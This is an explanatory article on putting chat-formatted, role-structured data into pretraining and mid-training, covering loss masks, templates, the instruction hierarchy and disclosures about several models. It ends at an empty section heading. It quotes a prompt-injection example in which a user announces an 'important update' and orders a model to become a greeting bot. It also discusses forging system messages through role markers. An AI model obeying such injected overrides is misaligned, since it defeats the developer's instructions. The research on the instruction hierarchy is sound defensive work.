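# Adding chat-formatted and role-structured data during pretraining and mid-training

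## Training stages, message roles and the claim that pretraining lacks them

A chat assistant built on a large language model receives its input as a list of messages, each labelled with a source such as "system", "user" or "assistant". The model processes this list as one long string of text. Developers first train the model on large amounts of ordinary text, much of it from the web, and traditionally introduced the conversation format only afterwards, in a short final phase. Many now mix instructions, answers and sometimes fully formatted chats into the earlier training. This raises the questions of whether models fresh from the earlier stages can still be said to have never seen a role, and whether earlier exposure makes the finished model follow the system message more reliably when a user contradicts it.

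### From next-token prediction to a chat assistant

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training compares this prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical weights) to make that token more likely. The quantity that training reduces is the loss:

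loss = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Σ mₜ

Here xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model assigned to it. The factor mₜ is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't, and these values form the loss mask. The model still uses tokens with mₜ = 0 to predict what follows, but it isn't trained to produce them.

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage. The model learns to predict the next token across a huge corpus, normally with every token counting towards the loss. Mid-training comes next. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a stage with the same next-token objective but a smaller, curated mix of data, often with a learning rate (the size of each parameter update) that falls towards zero. Developers use the term inconsistently. The survey notes that phi-3.5's developers meant a phase for multilingual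 and long-context data, while Yi-Lightning's developers meant a transitional period in which they shifted the data mix in a controlled way.

The base model is the checkpoint, or saved copy, from before post-training. It may already have gone through mid-training, so it may have been trained on more than raw web text.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict the replies in example conversations. Training typically masks the loss on everything except the assistant's words. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) explain in *IH-Challenge* that SFT raises the likelihood of fixed samples, whereas in RL the model writes its own responses, a reward function grades them, and training favours the ones that scored well.

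OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the proportions, because its makers published all of its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, built a tool that searches this data for verbatim matches with the model's output, and they list its size by stage:

| Stage | Tokens (billions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,575 | 99.2% |
| Mid-training | 34 | 0.74% |
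| Post-training | 1.6 | 0.035% |

The post-training share is 1.6 divided by a total of about 4,611. These figures are dataset sizes, not counts of the tokens the model processed. Developers can train on a dataset more than once, and RL adds text that the model writes during training. Liu and colleagues also excluded from the mid-training figure any source that already appeared in pretraining. Even ten times as much post-training data would make up only about a third of one percent of the total.

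### Roles, templates and the system message

A role is the labelled source of a message. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, lists three traditional roles. The system message opens the conversation and gives the model instructions that the user neither writes nor sees. User messages come from the person using the product, and assistant messages are the model's replies. Newer formats often add a developer role and a tool role for search results and program output.

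A chat template turns a list of messages into one string. For each message, it writes a marker showing whose message it is, then the content, then an end marker. Sebastian Raschka's *why prompt templates matter* explains that in training the template renders the complete conversation, including the assistant's reply and its closing marker, while in use the conversation stops after the user's message. The template may then have to append a marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues the string as it would continue a web page. A base model given a question without a template may continue with an answer or with more questions.

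Most current templates mark roles with special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structural rather than linguistic meaning. An application can prevent typed text from being encoded as these tokens, so that a user can't forge a system message by typing its marker. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open multimodal model, describes a template that writes an empty system block when a conversation has no system message, so that nothing a user controls can occupy that position.

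Roles with the same name can have different authority in different chat formats. In Apertus 1.5, the developer message declares which tools the model may use, while in OpenAI's format it contains instructions and ranks between the system and user messages. A model has to learn what each role is for from the data its developers choose.

The ranking itself goes by the name of the instruction hierarchy. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, introduced it at OpenAI, with system messages above user messages and user messages above the output of tools. They argued that many attacks on chat applications succeed because models often treat the developer's text and a stranger's text as equally important. Guo and colleagues give the current OpenAI order (system, developer, user, tool) and state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ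 be the set of responses that the i-th role would accept, counting down from the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a test conversation that illustrates the rule. The system message requires at least ten sentences, and the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. No response can meet both limits, so the user's limit is dropped and the right reply is a blog post of at least ten sentences. Applying the formula to the whole user message would also remove the request for a blog post, but Guo and colleagues clearly intend to discard only the conflicting instruction. System-message priority is the tendency to resolve such conflicts in the system message's favour. It is often weak. None of the six post-trained models that Geng and colleagues tested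 obeyed the system message alone in even half of the cases on average.

Most user instructions don't conflict with anything. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a car-sales bot whose user asks it to speak Spanish; the bot should comply. Some messages contain no instruction at all. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that an email returned by a tool is data when the user wants a summary, but the same email can count as an instruction in another context. So besides a list of ranks, a model needs the ability to recognise when two messages contain incompatible instructions.

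### The argument from absence

Why would a model that follows instructions well be bad at ranking them? One explanation blames the order of training:

1. Web documents carry no ranked message sources. Nothing in them consistently marks one passage as having authority over another.
2. Role markers arrive only in post-training.
3. Post-training is very short beside pretraining.
4. Therefore the model learns system-message priority only weakly.

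The four steps of this argument come from different papers, and none of the papers named here contains all four. Of the four, the second is stated most plainly. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) says that base models, unlike instruction-tuned ones, have no designated chat templates or role-specific tokens. This is a background assumption rather than a finding, given in an appendix on prompt wording as a reason for prompting base models differently.

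*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match for the fourth step. It states that the precedence of system messages is "not directly programmed but learned", through supervised or reinforcement learning, and is therefore open to accidental errors and deliberate manipulation. This falls short of step 4 because the point is that learned behaviour offers no guarantee, which would apply equally to behaviour learned in pretraining.

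The published abstract of *Control Illusion* comes closer to comparing pretraining with post-training. Geng and colleagues report that framing an instruction in terms of authority, expertise or consensus influenced models more than the system and user roles did. They suggest that models learn these social structures in pretraining, and that the effect may outweigh that of post-training. If so, models do learn something from pretraining about whose instructions to prioritize, but they associate that priority with bosses, experts and majorities rather than with system messages. The study compared only finished models, and the link to pretraining is the researchers' interpretation.

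*Don't Forget the Enjoin*, by Shi, Wan and colleagues, says in a figure caption that a model should ideally direct its attention mainly to the system instruction, "as it does during pretraining". Taken literally, this contradicts steps 1 and 2, because it assumes that pretraining contains system instructions and teaches models to favour them. However, the caption introduces a fine-tuning method, and the assumption may be only loose wording.

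Anyone with access to the data can check step 2, and it no longer holds for every model. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), for instance, describes pretraining text that already used the special token on which the model's chat template later relied. Step 3 is right about quantity, but a small share of tokens doesn't imply a small effect. The same 0.035% very reliably teaches a model to answer instead of rambling on, to stop when the answer is finished, and to not write the user's next line.

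So the inference to step 4 needs an extra premise. A rival explanation is that post-training may be long enough but contain too few examples in which the system message and the user disagree. Mu and colleagues note that few developers have shared details of their training data for system prompts, and that the public datasets on precedence rely on a handful of handwritten system messages or on procedurally generated ones. Wallace and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both strengthened the hierarchy with post-training alone, which fits the rival explanation better than it fits the argument from absence. It doesn't refute the argument, since earlier exposure might have helped further. But if the problem is too few examples of conflict, moving chat formatting into pretraining will do little to teach models which message takes priority unless those examples are included.

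### Four meanings of "role structure"

Whether pretraining lacks role structure depends on what the phrase covers, and people use it for at least four kinds of training text.

The loosest form of role structure is the instruction–answer pair. A Stack Exchange question and its answer already have this shape without special formatting. Tu and colleagues count question–answer pairs and instruction data among the usual ingredients of mid-training. If such pairs are enough, the claim that pretraining lacks role structure is out of date. However, a pair contains only one source of instructions, so it cannot show how to rank several.

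Turns labelled in words are closer to a chat. *Training Dynamics of a 1.7B LLaMa Model* (2024) used such a format, borrowed from the chat model Vicuna. The format opens with a sentence announcing a chat between "a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant", then labels the turns "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:". The developers applied it in post-training, but the labels are ordinary text, much like those in plays, interviews and chat logs on the web. A model can learn from such text that speakers alternate and that each has a role, but it can't learn a secure boundary between them because any user can type the word ASSISTANT. The opening sentence is where a system message would be and includes an instruction to be polite, but nothing in the format puts it in conflict with what the user wants.

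Role tokens are different because they don't occur in ordinary web text. If a reserved token never appears in pretraining, the model starts post-training with no useful associations for it. Developers can change this by formatting some pretraining documents with the tokens, so that the model learns early where messages begin and end and which of them call for a reply. The model must learn separately which message takes priority when they conflict. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes an experiment on fine-tuned models in which researchers inserted non-essential text into the system message before the key instruction. The models stopped telling the roles apart, even though the instruction was still inside the system message. The researchers concluded that the models had given special status only to the text nearest the beginning. Models can learn this shortcut because the system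 message always comes first in the usual training data, so "obey whatever comes first" fits that data about as well as "obey the system role".

The strictest meaning is system messages with conflict examples, which are training conversations where two sources give incompatible instructions and the reply follows one of them. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the system message asks for the main verbs in the sentences that follow. The user's text announces an important update and orders the model to act as a greeting bot and output only "Howdy, partner!" The target reply is "are, output", the verbs in the user's text. The same researchers also made examples without conflicts. They split a compound instruction such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" across different roles and trained the model to reply as it would have to the whole instruction. Without these non-conflicting examples,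 a model could learn to ignore users altogether.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026), which proposes a model architecture that tracks where each piece of text came from, states the requirement most exactly: the source of a piece of text, not its content, must determine the correct behaviour. It adds that neither generic instruction-tuning corpora nor existing prompt-injection datasets label which spans come from which source, so even much post-training data fails this test. The greeting-bot example passes because moving the order to say "Howdy, partner!" to the system message and the verb task to the user message changes the correct reply, although the two instructions stay the same. Instruction–answer pairs, word labels and role tokens without such conflicts give almost the same training loss whether or not the model has learned any ranking.

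## How a conversation is written into pretraining text

A three-message conversation can show what a text format preserves and what it loses. Suppose the system message is "Answer only in French," the user writes "What is the capital of Peru? Please answer in English," and the assistant replies "La capitale du Pérou est Lima." This is a conflict example because the system message and the user ask for different languages. The assistant follows the system message. To use the conversation as training text, a developer has to join the messages into one string. The usual formats keep the messages unchanged and differ only in what they add around them.

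### Three formats for the same messages

The table lists what each format puts at each position. The last column follows ChatML, OpenAI's Chat Markup Language, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as an early attempt to standardize message formatting.

| Position in the string | Blank lines | Worded labels | Role tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system message | Nothing | "System" and a colon | Start token, the word "system", line break |
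| Between system message and user message | Empty line | Empty line, "User" and a colon | End token, line break, start token, the word "user", line break |
| Between user message and reply | Empty line | Empty line, "Assistant" and a colon | End token, line break, start token, the word "assistant", line break |
| After the reply | Nothing | Nothing | End token |

If only blank lines separate the messages, the training text reads "Answer only in French. / What is the capital of Peru? Please answer in English. / La capitale du Pérou est Lima.", where each slash stands for a blank line. Nothing marks "Answer only in French" as a system message, or even as a separate message, because people also put blank lines between the paragraphs of a single message. The text reads most naturally as one person asking for French and then changing their mind, so the right answer would be in English. A model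 trained on the French reply might learn to follow the earlier of two conflicting instructions, which is wrong when a user is correcting a mistake.

Labels in ordinary words solve most of this. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) traces one of the earliest such formats to Anthropic and notes that a base model adapts to it easily, though it may confuse a label with the same word used in another context. If the user in the Peru conversation pasted in a film script with a character called System, the string would contain the same label twice, once for the system message and once for the character.

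Role tokens remove this ambiguity. *Chapter 25*, Silberstein's walkthrough of Andrej Karpathy's small training codebase nanochat, shows that the literal text of a role token splits into seven ordinary tokens, whereas the real marker is a single reserved token. So a program could convert the third string back into the original list of messages without error. With worded labels, it could do this only if no message contained a label, and with blank lines it couldn't do it at all.

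ChatML needs only two special tokens, one to start a message and one to end it. The role name that follows the start token is an ordinary word, as the format example in Hugging Face's *a smol course* shows. PLaMo 2 has a single separator token, while nanochat gives the user and the assistant a start token and an end token each. These choices probably affect what a model can carry over from ordinary text. In ChatML, the model can use whatever it has learned about the word "system", but it learns nothing from ordinary text about a reserved token that marks the start of a user message.

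Role tokens don't guarantee separate roles, either. nanochat has no system role, so when a conversation opens with a system message, its code adds that message to the start of the first user message, separated only by a blank line, as in the blank-line format. For the Peru conversation, the model would receive a single user message that asks for French and then for English.

### Which tokens count towards the loss

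Role tokens let a model represent who asked for French. The reply and the loss mask determine whether training rewards the model for giving that request priority. *How Far Can Camels Go* (2023), the paper on the first Tülu models, sums the masked loss from the previous section without dividing by the number of counted tokens. SFT counts only the assistant's tokens in the loss, while pretraining normally counts all tokens.

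The difference is easiest to see with the example. Let S, U and A stand for the system message, the user message and the assistant's reply, and ignore the markers between them. The probability of the whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before, so the two losses are:

L(pretraining) = −log p(S) − log p(U | S) − log p(A | S, U)

L(SFT) = −log p(A | S, U)

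The first two terms of the pretraining loss train the model to write system messages and the user messages likely to follow them. This may well teach it something about roles, for instance that users ask questions and system messages contain standing instructions. But neither term depends on the reply, so neither can reward the model for obeying one role over the other. Any direct pressure to prioritize system messages comes from the third term, which is also in the SFT loss.

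Even in the third term, most of the reply has little to do with priority. The first word settles the choice between French and English. Once the reply has begun with "La", a competent model will continue in French whether or not it has learned any ranking. Counting words instead of tokens, the conversation has 20 words, 6 of them in the reply, so the deciding word is 1 of 20 words in the loss under the pretraining mask and 1 of 6 under the SFT mask. This puts pretraining at a modest disadvantage, which a developer could offset with a little over three times as many conflict examples. In either stage, conversations without conflict dilute the signal much more.

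Developers usually build the mask together with the string. NVIDIA's *Stage 1*, the SFT recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano, splits the formatted conversation into chunks tagged by role, tokenizes them, and derives the mask from the tags. It then shifts the mask by one position, because the model's output at each position predicts the next token. Without the shift, the loss would skip the first token of every reply, which determines the reply's language in the Peru conversation. The loss also has to include the reply's end marker, or the model gets no training in when to stop.

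nanochat has used both masks. Willison describes the version from its release, which trained a model of about 561 million parameters on web text and then mid-trained it on 568,000 examples: 460,000 conversations from a dataset called SmolTalk, 100,000 multiple-choice questions and 8,000 school mathematics problems. According to Silberstein, this mid-training inserted the role tokens and otherwise worked exactly like the earlier training, so the model also learned to write the user's side. SFT followed, with the loss computed only on the assistant's tokens, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain in a course exercise built on nanochat. A later version of the SFT script, which drixo posted as *nanochat-train / scripts /chat_sft.py*, starts directly from the base checkpoint and uses the assistant-only mask throughout. With that change, nanochat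 no longer has a stage in which the model practises writing user messages.

Mid-training doesn't have to compute the loss on every token. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a mid-training loss mask that depends on a special token in the text. In principle, a developer could also apply the assistant-only mask to chat data long before SFT. That stage would differ from SFT mainly in its timing and in the web text surrounding the chat data.

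### Packing several conversations into one sequence

Training sequences have a fixed length, and most conversations are much shorter, so developers pack several into each sequence. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* packed 200,000 conversations into 31,402 sequences of 8,192 tokens for its SFT stage, or about six per sequence. The conversations therefore averaged at most 1,290 tokens.

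The simplest method, wrapped packing, joins all the documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of the fixed length. Packing a dataset of those proportions this way would split up to one conversation in six. If a cut falls right after the system message "Answer only in French," the next sequence opens with a user who asks for English and an assistant who answers in French for no visible reason. Fragments like this train the model to ignore users, when the developer meant to teach it to respect the system message.

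Best-fit packing keeps conversations whole. The later nanochat script holds a buffer of a hundred conversations and repeatedly picks the longest one that fits into the remaining space. When none fits, it fills the space with padding, which doesn't count towards the loss. *SmolLM3* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training an open model with 3 billion parameters, reports using wrapped packing in mid-training, to "avoid providing too much structure to the model", and best-fit packing in SFT. It gives no measurements to show whether the extra structure would have done any harm.

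Packing also puts unrelated conversations in the same sequence. Unless the developer prevents it, the model can use everything earlier in the sequence when it predicts the next token, including the previous conversation's system message. It then has to learn from the boundary markers that earlier instructions, such as one to answer in French, no longer apply. SmolLM3's training used intra-document masking, which stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. This mask is separate from the loss mask.

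### Role tokens that pretraining never used

A language model represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding, which starts out random. Training adjusts a token's embedding when the token appears in the input. If a role token never appears in pretraining, its input embedding is still random when the model first sees chat data, so the model receives noise at the positions where messages begin and end.

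The output side of the model does change. At every position the model computes a score for each vocabulary item and converts the scores into probabilities. For item v, with score zᵥ and probability pᵥ, the slope of the loss is:

∂loss/∂zᵥ = pᵥ − 1 if v is the next token, and pᵥ if it isn't

An unused role token is never the next token during pretraining, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is always positive, and each update lowers that score. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns not to output role tokens, and chat training then has to reverse this. The loss on the first few role tokens is therefore high. With a vocabulary of 100,352 items, a uniform guess would give each token a loss of ln(100,352), or about 11.5, and the loss on a suppressed token is higher than that. Some models, including SmolLM3, use the same embeddings for input and output. In these models, the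 embedding of an unused token does change during pretraining, but only in ways that make the model less likely to output that token.

According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, a company that builds coding models, the chat tokens kept their random embeddings throughout pretraining and were first trained in mid-training. The larger model, M.1, then had gradient spikes (sudden, oversized training signals) and dead experts, meaning that some of the subnetworks among which the model distributes tokens no longer received any. Poolside fixed the problem by setting each chat token's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the ordinary tokens that spell it out, and by raising the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps.

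The simplicity of this remedy suggests that introducing role tokens late causes only a brief, manageable disruption. But the evidence is about training stability, and it doesn't show whether a model trained on the tokens only late ends up with weaker associations between a role and its authority.

A model with no chat training can look incapable when tested in an unfamiliar template. The model card for *pretraining priors d26 sft* (2026), a small research model trained with a modified nanochat, reports that the base checkpoint scored at random on questions wrapped in a chat template it had never seen. The model is only about as capable as GPT-2 XL, from 2019, so its score had little room to drop. But a test in an unseen format measures familiarity with the format as well as ability, which complicates comparisons between base models that have and haven't seen role tokens.

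### Olmo 3's comparison of formats

The same complication is the main difficulty in the most direct test of chat formatting in mid-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built the successor to OLMo 2. Ai2 planned to add examples from the SFT dataset of Tülu 3, one of its earlier projects, to the mid-training mix and needed to decide how to format them.

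They used microanneals, their term for short training runs that continue from a pretrained checkpoint. The standard version uses 5 billion tokens of the dataset being tested and 5 billion tokens of web text. The Tülu 3 pool contains only 1.61 billion tokens, so the format test presumably used one of their variants for small datasets. They compared the data without a chat template, with a template and its special tokens, and with a template in which ordinary text replaced the special tokens. The effect appears on two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CruxEval (questions about the inputs and outputs of short Python functions).

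| Format of the Tülu 3 data | GSM8K | CruxEval |
|---|---|---|
| No chat template | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| Template in ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |
| Template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |

Ettinger and colleagues say the score fell to zero mainly because of problems with answer parsing. The models trained with special tokens consistently produced those tokens in their answers, which disrupted the program that extracts the answer for scoring. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model lost its ability to do arithmetic. But the paper reports no scores with the special tokens stripped out, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to parsing alone.

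They also conclude that the template itself isn't the cause, since the ordinary-text version did almost as well as the version without a template. That seems right, though the ordinary-text version did lose 3.4 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on CruxEval. If they used GSM8K's standard test set of about 1,320 problems, the sampling error of the difference is about 2 points, so the template may lower scores slightly or not at all.

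Ettinger and colleagues attribute the large drop to the introduction of special tokens that the model hadn't seen in pretraining, but this explanation is less certain. The chat data itself trains a model to surround messages with these tokens, so a model trained with them from the start might also put them in its answers. They didn't test this, which would require including role tokens from the beginning of pretraining and then running the same comparison.

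A second result from the same project also suggests that GSM8K scores are sensitive to format. The researchers found that the mid-training data contained all of GSM8K's test questions, and removing these leaked problems raised the score. They cite an explanation from Marin's developers, who built another open model, that the leaked problems were in a different format from the evaluation. If a difference in format can cancel out the advantage of having seen the test, it can also hide an ability the model has.

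Ai2 dropped the template, joined the messages with blank lines, and left the special tokens for SFT. This is reasonable for a base model that people will prompt with plain text, where stray role tokens are a nuisance. It matters much less for a model that will become an assistant, because SFT will train it to produce an end token anyway. The format comparison covers only base models, with no SFT afterwards, so it can't show which format produces the better assistant. It also didn't measure system-message priority, and Ai2 chose the one format in which a model can't tell the system message in the Peru conversation from the user's.

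### Developers who introduce role tokens earlier

Qwen, Alibaba's model team, made the opposite choice for its Qwen3.5 base models, training the start and end tokens before release so that others can fine-tune the models efficiently with the official chat template, without training the embeddings. In 2023, *Qwen Technical Report* had favoured ChatML because its special tokens didn't appear in pretraining. The two positions can be reconciled, because the aim in 2023 was to keep the markers distinct from ordinary words, and a reserved token stays distinct if it appears in pretraining only where a message starts or ends.

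Hugging Face introduced the ChatML template to SmolLM3 during mid-training. It trained the model for four passes over 35 billion tokens of worked reasoning, or about 140 billion tokens. That is roughly seventeen times the 8 billion or so tokens used in SFT, so chat formatting is not always confined to a brief final phase. However, the mid-training data came from collections of reasoning traces, and Hugging Face mentions no examples in which the system message and the user disagree. In the finished model, a flag in the system message turns extended reasoning on or off, which teaches the model to consult the system message but not what to do when a user objects.

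PLaMo 2's developers started earlier still, and their pretraining data shaped the chat template. The first PLaMo separated messages with a Markdown-style heading, as in the Alpaca format. For PLaMo 2, they replaced the heading with a reserved token and used it in pretraining, where they tagged data-transformation tasks with the roles "input" and "output". They later kept "input" as a role name in the chat template to match that data, although the name isn't standard in chat software. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* credits this approach with a seamless transition to post-training but includes no comparison with a model trained on the token only later. The two roles mark a task's material and its result, and neither has authority over the other.

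*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) is an extreme case because its pretraining corpus consists entirely of chat. It takes the English conversations from three existing SFT dialogue datasets and writes them in one format with explicit tokens at the turn boundaries. It pretrains models from scratch on the resulting 1.485 billion tokens with the ordinary next-token objective, then fine-tunes them on another 323.4 million tokens in the same format. The role tokens are among the most frequent items in the training text, and their embeddings get updates from the first steps.

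## What released base models have already seen

A corpus made entirely of chat is still unusual. The claim that base models have never been trained on role-structured text concerns the large checkpoints that companies and research institutes publish for others to build on. The main evidence about what those models were trained on is what their developers disclose. Some developers list every source with its token count, while others publish only one ambiguous line on a web page.

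### Olmo 3's mid-training mix

Olmo 3 is among the best-documented cases. Ettinger and colleagues itemize its 100-billion-token mid-training mix, which includes four kinds of material structured as a request followed by an answer.

| Material | Tokens (billions) | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from the Tülu 3 SFT dataset | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| Flan | 5.0 | 5.0% |
| Thinking traces, from nine sources | 8.3 | 8.3% |
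| Synthetic question–answer pairs, from three sources | 13.9 | 13.9% |

Flan uses templates to turn older benchmark datasets into instructions. The thinking traces are worked solutions in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Language models produced the question–answer pairs by rewriting Reddit threads, Wikipedia passages and other web text. Ai2 says it included the instruction data and the traces to prepare the model for post-training. Its share of conversations is ordinary by current standards. Tu and colleagues give 1% of training samples as an example of a small amount of instruction data in mid-training.

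The four groups make up 28% of the mid-training mix but a much smaller share of all the training data. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in mid-training and another 100 billion in a final stage that lets it handle longer texts. The 1.1 billion tokens of conversation are 0.02% of that total. The final stage takes 66% of its tokens from the mid-training mix, so if Ai2 sampled the mix evenly, the model processed about 1.8 billion tokens of conversation, or 0.03% of the total. Counted the same way, the four groups together make up about 0.8%.

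That 0.03% is close to the 0.035% share for OLMo 2's entire post-training dataset, which had 1.6 billion tokens. So before post-training, Olmo 3 had already processed about as much conversation data as OLMo 2's developers used to make an assistant. The effect may differ, because Olmo 3's conversations were mixed with a hundred times as much other text and had no role labels.

The number of conversations that contain a system message is harder to determine, because Ai2's table gives counts for tokens and documents but not roles, and the blank-line format removed the role labels from the training text. Finding the number would require checking the original Tülu 3 conversations. Even if all 1.45 million of them opened with a system message, they would make up only 0.6% of the 236 million documents in the mix.

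Olmo 3's training data also included conversations that didn't involve an assistant. One mathematics source, with 0.9 billion tokens, contains discussions of solutions in conversational English. For the long-text stage, Ai2 inserted generated tasks into scientific papers. These tasks could take twelve forms, including a dialogue between a professor and a student, a debate, a game show and a movie scene. Text like this usually names its speakers, though Ai2 doesn't describe the labels. A model can learn from it that a professor and a student talk differently, but is much less likely to learn that one speaker's instruction cancels another's.

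### Qwen3.5 and an unanswered question

Alibaba's Qwen team discloses only one thing about role structure in its Qwen3.5 base models, in a single sentence saying that it trained the control tokens (the start and end markers) so that others can fine-tune the models without training the embeddings. On the card for the 9-billion-parameter model, this refers to methods such as LoRA, which freeze the original weights and train small additional matrices. The model has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, so training the embeddings as well would add about a billion parameters to methods meant to train few.

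The reason is convincing, but the card doesn't specify what text the tokens appeared in, and its description is consistent with any of three methods. Qwen could have mixed ordinary SFT conversations into the last part of pretraining, wrapped plain documents in the template without any real dialogue, or run a short separate phase that updated only the embeddings of the control tokens. The first method would give a base model some practice as an assistant, while the third would change almost nothing besides those embeddings.

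The card is also inconsistent about how the 9B model was trained. Qwen describes the model as "pre-trained only," but lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training" in the specifications. On the card for the larger 35B-A3B base model, Qwen makes the same remark about control tokens and lists only "Pre-training." Someone probably copied the 9B entry from the card of the finished chat model.

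A developer experienced with base models wanted to build a complete post-training pipeline on the 9B model, and asked Qwen on the model's public discussion page whether "base" still meant what it used to. The developer listed the kinds of training that would spoil the experiment, including SFT, preference optimization, safety training, and mid-training on instruction, chat or tool-use data. The developer also distinguished between training the control tokens and training the model to behave as the chat template implies. A high-level answer would have been enough, the developer said, but there was no reply as of 28 July 2026.

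### Two versions of Seed-OSS-36B

ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models* (2025) presents two versions of a 36-billion-parameter base model, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data and one without. The stated reason for releasing the second is that such data may affect research on post-training. The pair is the closest thing to a controlled comparison among released models of this size.

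| Benchmark | With instruction data | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 81.7 | 61.3 | +20.4 |
| MBPP | 80.6 | 74.6 | +6.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.1 | 60.4 | +4.7 |
| HumanEval | 76.8 | 75.6 | +1.2 |
| AGIEval (English) | 70.7 | 70.1 | +0.6 |
| BBH | 87.7 | 87.2 | +0.5 |
| GSM8K | 90.8 | 90.3 | +0.5 |
| TriviaQA | 82.1 | 81.9 | +0.2 |
| MMLU | 84.9 | 84.8 | +0.1 |
| SimpleQA | 5.8 | 7.4 | −1.6 |
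| GPQA Diamond | 31.7 | 35.2 | −3.5 |

ByteDance is right that instruction data improves performance on most benchmarks. Nine of eleven scores went up, but the median gain is half a point. The average gain is 2.6 points, which falls to 0.9 without MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

Several of the small differences are probably noise. The model card for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, another open model, lists standard errors of 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond, 1.1 on GSM8K and 0.3 on MMLU. These errors depend mainly on how many questions a test has, so they should be similar for Seed-OSS. The loss on GPQA Diamond could therefore easily be chance, but the gains on MATH and MMLU-Pro are harder to explain that way. The loss on SimpleQA also looks real, since that test of factual recall has more than 4,000 short questions. Two training runs on the same data would also differ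 somewhat, and ByteDance reports only one model of each kind.

The gain is 20 points on MATH but only half a point on GSM8K, where both models already solve about 90% of the problems and have little room to improve. The instruction data may also have included many problems like those in MATH, or taught the model to present its solutions in the way the scoring program requires. ByteDance doesn't disclose enough to tell. Its model card doesn't state how much instruction data there was, at what point in the 12 trillion tokens it came, or what replaced it in the other version. The card also doesn't describe the format, so the examples could be bare pairs, labelled turns or full chats with system messages.

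ByteDance gave the plain name, Seed-OSS-36B-Base, to the model that had seen instructions, and added a suffix for the one that hadn't. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025) confirms that the company built its assistant on the model that had seen instructions. ByteDance published no assistant built on the other, so all the differences in the table are in the base models' general ability. Anyone could give both checkpoints identical post-training and test how each resolves conflicts between the system message and the user, because both are free to download and modify.

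### A base model advertised as having no instruction data

Arcee AI, an American company that trains open models, presents the lack of instruction data in Trinity-Large-TrueBase as a selling point. The release is a checkpoint of a 398-billion-parameter model, saved after 10 trillion tokens and before the learning rate began to fall. Arcee AI lists the checkpoint's instruction data as "None" and says it released the checkpoint because most base models include instruction data, a final phase of falling learning rates, or early alignment training. In its blog post *Trinity Large*, the company calls the checkpoint "what many would consider a true base model."

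However, TrueBase very likely saw web text that a model had rewritten. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mix for which DatologyAI, a data company, generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion of these are web documents rewritten by a model, some of them as question–answer pairs. Training used 17 trillion tokens in three phases, in the proportions 13, 4 and 3. The first phase took about 11 trillion, so TrueBase comes from within it. The later phases contain more mathematics and code, but all three draw on the same mixture.

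If the 6.5 trillion tokens were spread evenly over the mix, TrueBase was trained on more than 3 trillion of them. Arcee's report doesn't state how much of this was in question–answer form, but even 1% would be over 30 billion tokens, more than all the request-and-answer material in Olmo 3's mid-training mix.

Arcee's label is accurate in the sense the company evidently intends, where "instruction data" means examples written to train an assistant. Arcee also states that the checkpoint comes without instruction formatting. A web page about volcanoes rewritten as questions and answers is arguably just a web page in another form. But the question-and-answer form is also role structure in the loosest sense, and a model trained on billions of tokens of it has learned that answers follow questions. TrueBase's 80% score on GSM8K, when given eight worked examples, therefore doesn't show what a model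 learns from untouched web text.

The same training run also produced a full base model at 17 trillion tokens. On the *Trinity-Large-Base* model card, Arcee AI states that this checkpoint precedes any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, but it uses the phrase "no instruction data" only for TrueBase. This suggests but does not confirm that the last 7 trillion tokens included some instruction data.

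### SFT-style data as a standard ingredient

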